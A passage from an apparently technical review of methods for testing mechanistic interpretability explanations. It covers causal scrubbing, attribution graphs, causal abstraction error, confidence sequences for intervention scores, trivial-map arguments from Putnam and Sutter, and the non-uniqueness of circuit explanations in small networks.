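4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds each part in step 2, until it reaches the input.
5. It computes the output from these mixed activations and scores it against the right answer for the reference input.

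The program averages the scores over many reference inputs.

One hypothesis is that the hidden unit represents a + b and the direct connection carries c. If the reference input is (1, 0, 0), the program could take the hidden unit's value from the input (0, 1, 1), where a + b is also 1, and the direct connection's value from (1, 1, 0), where c is also 0. Network A then outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct. In network B, the hidden unit is 2 on (0, 1, 1) and the direct connection carries 1 on (1, 1, 0), so the output is 3.

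Over all possible choices, A is right every time and B is right 37.5% of the time. G, whose hidden unit has no effect, also scores 37.5%, because its direct connections from a and b are unimportant under the hypothesis and the program scrambles them. Answers taken from random other inputs would be right 31% of the time, so B and G do little better than chance. The variant of A that stores the sum as 0, 5 or 10 passes without rescaling, since the method checks only which inputs are equivalent under the hypothesis.

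The score still depends on which inputs are used. On the four inputs where a equals c, B scores 100% because b + c and a + b are equal. The Redwood post acknowledges this problem and also lists hypotheses the method cannot test because no two inputs in the dataset share the required value.

Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is the result with shuffled labels. One hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Adding detail about how two of the heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding detail about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, which create more chances to lower the score, so a vague account can score higher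 than a detailed one that is nearly right.

They also tested an explanation of induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier. The simple version recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by revising the explanation, partly by allowing for heads that compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and use information from additional paths. A false hypothesis can also score too well if it omits heads that lower the probability of the right answer, because scrambling them may improve the output and hide other gaps in the hypothesis.

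One of the post's authors later commented that its core contribution was negative results, and that Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the post. He now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing successfully on many very small models.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

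Heads and neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. They trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to reproduce the layers' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the word "digital" or an instruction to name a sport.

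A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's output for the MLP output in every layer, and small errors in one layer can grow in later ones. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model built from the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases.

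To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add this difference back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other, and the scaling factors that normalise activations. This local replacement model produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

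This match provides no evidence about the mechanism. Even a transcoder with no active features would produce it, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output.

The researchers calculate an attribution graph from the local replacement model. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them, so a feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Error terms have no incoming edges, so any influence that starts at one remains unexplained. The graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

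The evidence comes from changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the size. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues describe such tests as generally consistent with their graphs, with some deviations.

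The tests kept the attention patterns fixed while changing the features, so they could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention, which the graph also omits. For a prompt about an acronym, the tests also applied each change over a range of layers chosen to maximise its effect on the output. The direction of an effect and the features it reaches are therefore better evidence than its size. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

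## Measuring agreement and stating its uncertainty

Intervention tests produce scores, such as an IIA of 0.9 or the 87% of the logit difference that a circuit recovers. A score is useful only if it gets worse when the explanation is wrong. It also comes from a limited number of runs, so it may differ from the score over all possible runs.

### Scores that detect a wrong explanation

To find out which scores detect wrong explanations, researchers need systems whose right explanation they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems, including a simulated gas, a predator-prey population, several electronic circuits, and a transformer that the Tracr compiler produced from a known program. For each system, they wrote a simpler model and a translation map by hand. They then made invalid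 versions, for example by making the transformer's simpler model rank numbers in reverse.

Over thirty metrics were tested on valid and invalid explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good metric had to give an error of at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. None of the metrics that compared only outputs, how outputs respond to inputs, or what information the internal states contain was reliable. Only metrics based on causal abstraction consistently separated valid from invalid explanations.

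Méloux and colleagues also built six small systems to test particular failures. Each has a valid explanation and an invalid one that fits the system's ordinary behaviour and fails only under certain interventions. They ran every metric 100 times on both explanations and checked whether its scores differed significantly between them. The table compares IIA with their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), with and without a step that disturbs the variables an explanation leaves out.

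| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without disturbing left-out variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a variable that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong values, and a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It treats a side effect as a step towards the output | Caught | Caught | Caught |
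| It is wrong about a state that ordinary inputs never produce | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It treats a step towards the output as a side effect | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Some misses are less serious than others, and IIA's failure to detect the compensating step matters only if the claim is about the actual values of m. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then z = 2m/3 + 3. If a researcher copies m from a run on another input x′, both give z = 2x′ + 3, so IIA finds no difference. CAE does find one, because it sets m to the same number in both. For m = 6, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. But if the translation map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be correct, just as the variant of network A that stores 0, 5 and 10 was.

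The published equations also suggest that IIA should have detected a different pair of failures. In the last row of the table, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. Copying m from a run on x′ changes the system's output to 3x′ + 2 but leaves the explanation's at 3x + 2, which IIA should detect. In the row above, the explanation is wrong only about m = 1, but ordinary inputs produce only m = 0 and m = 2, so copying values from ordinary runs should never reveal the error. The source values or the variables to swap were presumably chosen in some other way in the benchmark, so the count of two out of six applies to one implementation of IIA.

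### The Causal Abstraction Error

CAE measures the gap between the two routes in the definition of causal abstraction, which are to intervene on the network N and translate the result, or to carry out the matching intervention in the simpler model M. With context u, intervention i and the maps τ, τᵤ and ω as before, the error in a single test is

e(u, i) = D(τ(N(u, i)), M(τᵤ(u), ω(i)))

where D is a distance between the values of the variables being scored. CAE is the average of these errors:

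CAE = E[e(u, i)]

The average runs over contexts u and interventions i, each drawn from a stated distribution. Beckers and colleagues used the error on the worst simple intervention instead of the average. An average is easier to estimate from samples, but it can hide a large error that occurs rarely.

Suppose a researcher scores the earlier networks by setting the partial sum to 0, 1 and 2 on all eight inputs and taking D to be the difference between the totals. Network A has an error of 0. Network B is off by 1 whenever a and c differ, so its error is 0.5. Changing Network G's hidden unit does not affect its output, and its error is 0.83.

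A researcher can draw interventions on the network and translate them into interventions on the simpler model, as the formula implies, or draw interventions on the simpler model and pick a matching network intervention at random. Both methods give a value of 0 to the same explanations, but they can give different values to the others.

Neither method checks the variables that the explanation leaves out. CAE therefore also overwrites those variables with random values in some of its tests. The simpler model has nothing that corresponds to them, so it predicts no change, and any change in the network's output raises the error.

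The omitted backup path, which Méloux and colleagues call the XOR leak, shows why this step is needed. According to the explanation, x determines m, m determines y, and two other variables, a and b, have no effect. In the valid system, y = m. In the invalid one,

y = m OR (a XOR b)

where a XOR b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. In ordinary runs a and b are equal, so the bracket is 0 and y equals m. Setting m to 0 or 1 also gives the predicted output. The explanation fails only when somebody changes a or b separately while m is 0. If m, a and b each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, this happens in a quarter of the tests.

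The result also depends on how a and b are disturbed. Setting both to zero would miss the leak, and so would copying both from the same other input, because they are equal there as well. Resampling has advantages over zeros, but here it reveals the leak only if a and b come from different inputs. Whether the leak matters depends on the claim. It never affects the undisturbed system, but an engineer who edits a could get an unexpected result.

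In the test with unreachable states, disturbing the left-out variables sometimes raised the error of the valid explanation, which made the invalid one harder to detect. Most of the ten systems in the benchmark have no left-out variables to disturb. Méloux and colleagues name two exceptions, but their own description of one of them, a logic circuit, implies that it has none either. The evidence for this step therefore comes mainly from the two small systems designed to need it.

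CAE can also grade approximate explanations. For a thin simulated gas, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023. The error rose towards 1 as the gas became denser, because the law ignores the forces between particles.

### Declaring the inputs and interventions

Every such score is an average, so it depends on what the researcher averages over. Asiaee makes this explicit in a framework called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The researcher declares an input distribution and an intervention distribution, and defines the target as

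θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1.

One of Asiaee's experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The full network has 512 units in its second hidden layer, and a reduced version keeps the 256 whose activations vary most. Each test takes two images and gives every retained unit a fixed chance of receiving its value from the second image. The score is 1 if the full and reduced networks then name the same digit. The average score is 0.990 when the chance is 10% and about 26 units change, but the same reduced network averages 0.689 when the chance is 50% and about 128 units change.

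Neither figure is the network's true fidelity. Swapping half the units mixes two images in a way that ordinary inputs may never produce, so a low score under that swap would matter for a claim about large edits but may not for one about ordinary use. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

A high score may also fail to distinguish between explanations. The recovery scores of Asiaee's indirect-object circuits with 3 and 13 heads differed by only 0.008. More runs would give a more precise estimate of this gap but would not make recovery a better test of the ten extra heads.

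The choice of replacement values is also part of the intervention distribution, and it can change which circuit scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the higher faithfulness score was also better at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the higher-scoring circuit was worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They also compared circuits made by editing known ones. In a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one, the higher-scoring edited circuit was worse in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were resampled and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

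With zeros, then, the score was no better than chance. However, Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure how well each circuit reproduced the answers, which favours resampling in this comparison. The errors that remained when both measurements used resampling are stronger evidence that the score itself can mislead.

### Checking results while a test is running

Once the researcher has declared what to average over, she can calculate how far her result might be from the true average. If she fixes the number of independent tests, n, in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

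observed average ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

which contains the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043.

In practice, people look at the results after 100 tests, again after 200, and stop when the score seems good enough. Each look adds another chance that the interval misses the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal distribution, looking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of at least one miss from 5% to about 14%, and looking after each of ten raises it to about 19%. A researcher who stops as soon as an interval lies above her target is more likely to report one of the misses.

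A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as she likes and stop testing for any reason. The simplest construction divides δ among the sample sizes, so that the interval after n tests misses the true average with probability at most 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The resulting intervals are wider, with a margin of 0.095 instead of 0.043 after 1,000 tests.

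Asiaee also uses a narrower kind based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 coin and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The researcher therefore rules out every m for which the gambler has reached 20 coins. When scores vary little, it takes few of them to rule out wrong values of m.

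For the reduced MNIST network with 10% swapping, the betting method took 64 tests to show that agreement was at least 0.90, while the simpler method took 1,141. A perfect match also took 64 tests. Asiaee limits the size of the bets, so against a disagreement rate of 10%, each agreement multiplies the money by at most 1.05. Reaching 20 coins therefore takes at least 62 tests, even with no disagreements.

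The narrower intervals can change a conclusion. Asiaee compared two other reduced networks on the same tests and found a difference of 0.033. The simpler method gave a margin of 0.067, which is too wide to show which network is better, while betting gave a margin of 0.016, which is narrow enough. For the circuits with 3 and 13 heads, the betting margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005, and their intervals still overlapped slightly.

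To check the guarantee, Asiaee repeated an evaluation 500 times under each of several conditions and counted how often the sequence contained the true value. For the betting method, this coverage ranged from 0.930 to 1.000. The appendix shows that the 0.930 belongs to a 90% sequence checked after every ten tests. With the same checking schedule, coverage was 0.966 for the 95% sequence and 0.992 for the 99% sequence. All the results are therefore at or above the guaranteed level.

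A researcher may also concentrate on interventions that have already caused failures, but a plain average would then exaggerate the failure rate. She can correct this by weighting each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution, divided by its probability under her own sampling. An intervention that she draws twice as often as declared then counts half. In Asiaee's comparison, sampling directed by past failures needed more tests than ordinary sampling. It took a median of 118 tests, against 88, to show that a weak network's agreement was below 0.70, and 3,800, against 1,217, to show that a good network's agreement was at least 0.90.

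Testing many components creates a problem similar to looking many times. If a researcher calculates a 95% interval for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, she should expect up to seven of the intervals to miss the true value. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by 144.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare error

About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the invalid explanations in the benchmark, because most of them were wrong often. Rare errors take longer. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of cases, the probability that n independent tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be at most 0.05:

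n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds for small p because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. An error that affects 1 case in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 tests.

By the same calculation, if 3,000 independent tests produce no failure, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. These figures hold only if she fixes the number of tests beforehand. If she does, 29 tests without a failure are enough for a bound of 10%, compared with the 64 that the betting method needed for a perfect match.

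The tests also have to be independent. Suppose somebody draws 3,000 prompts from the 15 indirect-object templates and finds no failure. If failures depend on the names, the bound may be close to 0.1%. If they depend on the sentence pattern, the prompts amount to only 15 independent tests, and the bound is about 18%.

Méloux and colleagues obtained a similar but more specific result with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence of length ℓ. The wrong explanation they tested fails only when the first number is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. They calculated that about 2.5ℓ interventions give a 95% chance of detecting the error, and their measurements for lengths from 2 to 15 closely matched this. The exact formula above gives between 2.2ℓ and 2.9ℓ over the same range and approaches 3ℓ for longer sequences, so the general rule still needs a factor of 3.

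### Uncertainty from the researcher's choices

None of these intervals shows how the result would change if the researcher set up the analysis differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured this for GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. It combined published options for the search method, replacement values, contrast prompts, score, size threshold, prompts and random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used.

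The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) located it in the late layers. Fixing the random seed, which determined which prompts the analysis sampled, only reduced disagreement to 73.1%, so an interval for sampling error would have left out nearly all of the disagreement. Using the same score throughout reduced disagreement to 59.4%. When the statement named only the layers and the circuits were the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

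The two most common statements may be less contradictory than they sound, because the circuit that Wang and colleagues found uses both earlier and later heads. Mahale replies that the circuits also behaved differently and agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The exact percentages are uncertain because more than half of the surviving combinations used the same one of the four scores, and the study covers one model and one task.

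*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), an earlier paper from Méloux's group, recommends repeating the search on at least 100 resampled versions of the data and comparing the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index. This is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The paper suggests an average above 0.8 as a preliminary standard for a stable circuit. Two circuits with 100 connections each must share at least 89 to exceed 0.8. The paper also recommends varying the replacement values, which resampling the data leaves unchanged.

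### What to state with a score

Asiaee's checklist asks for the input distribution, the intervention distribution, the score, a confidence sequence, and any correction for targeted sampling or multiple comparisons. The other results in this area add the treatment of left-out variables, the effect of different choices, and a simple rival for comparison. For the reduced MNIST network, a full statement would contain the following:

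| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and score | The reduced network names the same digit as the full one |
| Inputs | Pairs of MNIST images |
| Interventions | Each of the 256 retained units takes its value from the second image with a probability of 10% |
| Left-out variables | The test did not disturb the other 256 units |
| Result | Average agreement of 0.990 |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence sequence put agreement above 0.90 after 64 tests and above 0.95 after 252 |
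| Stopping rule | Stop when the lower bound passes the target |
| Alternatives tried | Twelve reduced networks in the main comparison |
| Effect of other choices | Agreement of 0.689 with 50% swapping |
| Simple rival | Agreement of 0.954 when the 256 units are chosen at random |

The last row shows that a random choice of units does almost as well under the same test, so an agreement of 0.990 gives little support for the units chosen.

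## Checking for trivial, illusory and rival matches

A score can be misleadingly high because the test is easy, or because the researcher may choose any translation map. With that freedom, she may find a map that fits whatever network she studies. Philosophers met this problem long before interpretability researchers did, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Putnam's rock

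In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Putnam compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with an automaton that alternates between "on" and "off". Signals from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so it is never in the same physical state twice. Putnam defines "on" as any state the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "off" as any state it passes through in the other three. By this definition, the rock alternates between on and off as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

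Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one trace of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to "off" from any state that translates as "on", however it got there. It would also need counterparts for the transitions that the automaton did not use on this run. Putnam's definition doesn't imply that the rock would still have gone to "off" if somebody had warmed it at 12:03. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Chalmers grants that a trace can be matched this easily but thinks implementation requires more. For a neural network, the corresponding difference is between an account that fits a log of activations and one that also predicts the results of interventions.

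Counterfactuals alone do not solve the problem, as Chalmers himself shows. He compares a machine that outputs 0 for every number with a machine that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Suppose the simple machine also keeps a record of every input and has a dial that stays where it is set. The record determines which state the prime-tester would be in, so a map can translate each record into that state. All the required counterfactuals are then true, and the simple machine counts as a prime-tester, although only the map involves any testing for primes.

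Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several components, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A false implementation would have to copy the whole previous state into every component. With three components, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, but Chalmers still wants a further condition that rules out such implementations in principle.

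### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. They allow the translation map to be any reversible function of each layer's activations, and they test with interchange interventions. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
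2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption has the same role as the input record in Chalmers's example. Network K, which also adds three bits, illustrates this. Its hidden unit takes the value 4a + 2b + c, and a later stage looks up the total for that value. K never forms a + b, but each of the eight inputs gives a different value, so a map can label each value with its input's a + b and c.

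If the base is 1, 0, 0 and the source is 1, 1, 1, model M, which adds a and b first, predicts 2 + 0 = 2. The hidden unit is 4 on the base, which the map labels "S = 1, c = 0", and 7 on the source, which it labels "S = 2, c = 1". Swapping in the source's S gives "S = 2, c = 0", the label for 6, so the researcher sets the hidden unit to 6, and K looks up the answer 2. The same method works for all 64 pairs. With different labels, K would also appear to add b and c first.

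Sutter and colleagues require the map to be reversible, so some combinations of labels that no input produces must have their own states. The third assumption ensures that states with the required outputs exist. Building such a map requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and the rest of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting.

The explosion in size that reassured Chalmers does little to rule out trivial matches here, because a layer can have room to encode the whole prompt. A layer with 1,000 activations of 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits, while a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs only about 1,600 bits.

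The theorem proves only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name ("Mary and John … Mary gave to") or the second ("Mary and John … John gave to"). They trained a flexible non-linear map to make the models' outputs match the algorithm's predictions after interchange interventions.

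Only the two larger models learn this task. But with the non-linear map, models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights, before any training. The theorem does not cover this experimental result, because these models do not meet the fifth assumption. The result is probably because a random network still carries most of its input forward, so the map could learn to compute the order of the names and write in activations that led to the right answer.

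The choice of map also changed conclusions about where a trained network stores information. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"), researchers could find the two comparisons in the early layers with linear maps, but scores were much lower in the third layer. With a non-linear map, scores were close to perfect in every layer. Researchers may therefore miss information that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow every map, they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

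### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond by making the choice of map part of the definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of permitted translations. They illustrate an unusual translation with a circuit that takes four inputs and judges whether two pairs show the same relation. Its two internal variables are D₁, which records whether the first pair match, and D₂, which holds the final answer. No variable records whether the second pair match, but a reversible translation can recover this by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal.

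Suppose the researcher now wants to set "the first pair match" to true and leave the second pair alone. She has to set D₁ to true and give D₂ a new rule that compares the third and fourth inputs. The circuit had no variable for that comparison until her intervention added one. The translation meets the formal conditions, but we can reasonably doubt that the original circuit compared the pairs separately.

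Each way of restricting or checking the map relies on an assumption about how networks store information:

| Restriction or check | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use single units only | Each variable has units of its own | It misses a variable spread over several units, as in network D |
| Use linear maps only | Each variable occupies a direction or plane in the space of activations | It misses other encodings |
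| Give each variable a separate part of the space | Variables do not share activations | It rejects networks in which they do |
| Prefer simple maps | Later layers use only what is easy to extract | Nobody has agreed how much accuracy a simpler map is worth |
| Test on new kinds of input | The network encodes the variable in the same way for all inputs | A powerful map may learn a general method for the task |
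| Repeat on a random network | Any success there is due to the map | Training can make a network harder to map |

Researchers usually choose linear maps. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear encodings for arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment, syntax and other tasks. In 2025 they knew of no case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. However, most of these studies tested only for linear encodings, so they would probably have missed non-linear ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence, and a linear map cannot separate the two.

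Sutter and colleagues found some support for choosing a linear map in the largest Pythia model they tested. The linear map's score rose with the model's performance during training, while their most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. They are inclined to read this as evidence for linear encoding but say they cannot formally justify the inference. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

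Chalmers requires each variable to have its own region of the system. Without this requirement, any system that implements an automaton with unstructured states also implements the corresponding one with structured states, so the structure adds nothing. But a strict version of it would exclude ordinary computers with virtual memory, which can keep the same variable in different places at different times.

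The preference for simple maps revives an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers or compute them itself. Researchers proposed measuring a probe's capacity to memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the debate.

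Testing on new inputs showed the weakness of the non-linear maps more clearly. The maps scored well on unseen prompts when the names had appeared in training, but their score fell to a low level when the training and test prompts used different names. A random split of the prompts is therefore not enough, and the researcher should hold out whole names or sentence patterns.

In the random-network check, the researcher trains the same kind of map on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the random network scores as high as the trained one, the trained network's score is no evidence that it implements the algorithm. A random network does not always score lower than a trained one. The two smallest Pythia models, for example, were easier to map before training than afterwards. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models compress their activations into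 fewer directions, which makes the information harder to reach.

### The dormant pathway

Linear maps can also produce a false match. Network J is network G with an extra hidden unit, k. As in G, the three bits connect directly to the output unit, and a hidden unit h = a + b has no effect on the output. The extra unit computes k = max(0, a + b + c − 3), which is 0 on every input because the bits never add up to more than 3. It connects to the output unit with weight 2, so the output is a + b + c + 2k.

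The researcher now looks for the partial sum in the plane formed by h and k, and tries the diagonal direction, (h + k)/√2. For the base 1, 0, 0 and the source 1, 1, 1, model M predicts 2. The possible swaps give:

| What she swaps | h | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both h and k | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the diagonal direction | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

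The value along the diagonal is 1/√2 on the base and 2/√2 on the source. The swap raises it by 1/√2, which adds 0.5 to each unit. Since k has a weight of 2, its increase of 0.5 raises the output by 1. In general, if the partial sum is s on the base and s′ on the source, the swap sets k to (s′ − s)/2. The output becomes s + c + (s′ − s) = s′ + c, as M predicts.

The diagonal therefore passes all 64 tests, compared with 24 for h alone. But in ordinary runs, J passes no information to the output through either hidden unit. The unit h carries the partial sum but doesn't affect the output. The unit k could affect the output, but it carries no information. The swap moves information from h into k, which opens a pathway that J never uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find such a direction because it searches for any rotation that makes the outputs match.

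Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway like this one and give a false picture of the mechanism, which they called an interpretability illusion. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that Wu and colleagues argued in their 2024 reply, among other things, that explanations found with DAS are useful because they still let people predict and manipulate a network's behaviour. The paper considers the dispute resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

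Network J supports both sides. An engineer can reliably change the total by moving along the diagonal. But if she deletes h and k, expecting the network to lose the sum of a and b, the output will stay the same. Wu and colleagues' argument is therefore enough to support a claim about steering, but not one about how the network normally computes its answer.

A general test for illusory directions is harder to state. Rejecting every direction that partly consists of changes that don't affect the output would be too strict, because it would rule out the correct answer for network A. A's output is h + c, so raising h and lowering c by the same amount leaves it unchanged, and a step along h is an equal mixture of such a change and one that raises both. Two other checks expose the false match in J. Swapping the whole plane has no effect, although swapping one direction within it does. The successful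 swaps also set k to values, such as 0.5, that it never takes in an ordinary run.

### How many explanations pass

Several explanations can pass the same test even without a faulty map or a dormant pathway. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux's group measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

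"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" first deletes every possible selection of units and connections from a network trained on XOR, and keeps the circuits that still compute XOR perfectly. It then looks for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values are consistent with the unit's activations. The network contains 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations altogether.

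They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be written as "at least one bit is 1, but not both" or as "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". Their size limit allowed 56 such formulas, and they tested two by hand. Both matched the network with an IIA of 1, in a combined total of 159 ways.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to match an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

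These counts are high partly because the tests were lenient. The circuit search checked only whether a circuit worked with everything else deleted, and the interpretations only had to fit activations from ordinary inputs. The researchers acknowledge that IIA does not fully implement causal abstraction, which would also require an account of the parts an explanation leaves out. Stricter tests, such as disturbing those parts, should eliminate some of the rivals. But the researchers left out the larger circuits because there were too many to check, so their circuit counts are lower bounds. They tested only toy networks and do not claim to have shown the same for language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should explain why.

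They do not insist that an explanation be unique. If people need an explanation only to predict or control a network, several can serve equally well. If uniqueness matters, for example because people want to understand what the network does, the present criteria are not enough. Choosing the smallest circuit would not help much, since a rival with one extra unit may describe an entirely different process. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

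A researcher should not always prefer the explanation with the best fit. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm without the exception fits slightly worse, but it lets the researcher call the wrong answer a mistake and may predict more in the long run.

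A researcher can ask whether the surviving explanations disagree about anything her claim depends on. If two explanations of one network predict different results from a planned edit, she needs a test that distinguishes them before she makes the edit. She can use either one if they agree on every edit she might make.

### Comparing two networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva avoid part of this problem by asking only whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

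The method makes variants of each network by changing components that do not affect the behaviour under study. It then checks whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its original than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to its original only about half the time.

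After n rounds of two comparisons each, let s be the number of comparisons in which the variant was at least as close to its own original. The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variant is closer to its own original in every comparison, s = 2n and congruity is 0. If it is closer in half of them, s = n and congruity is 1. If it is closer in 110 of the 200 comparisons from 100 rounds, congruity is 0.9.

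Sun and Toneva first tested the method on their 600 transformers that detect permutations, whose procedures they knew. Four of the six procedures sort the numbers, and the other two count them. Congruity was high between transformers with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

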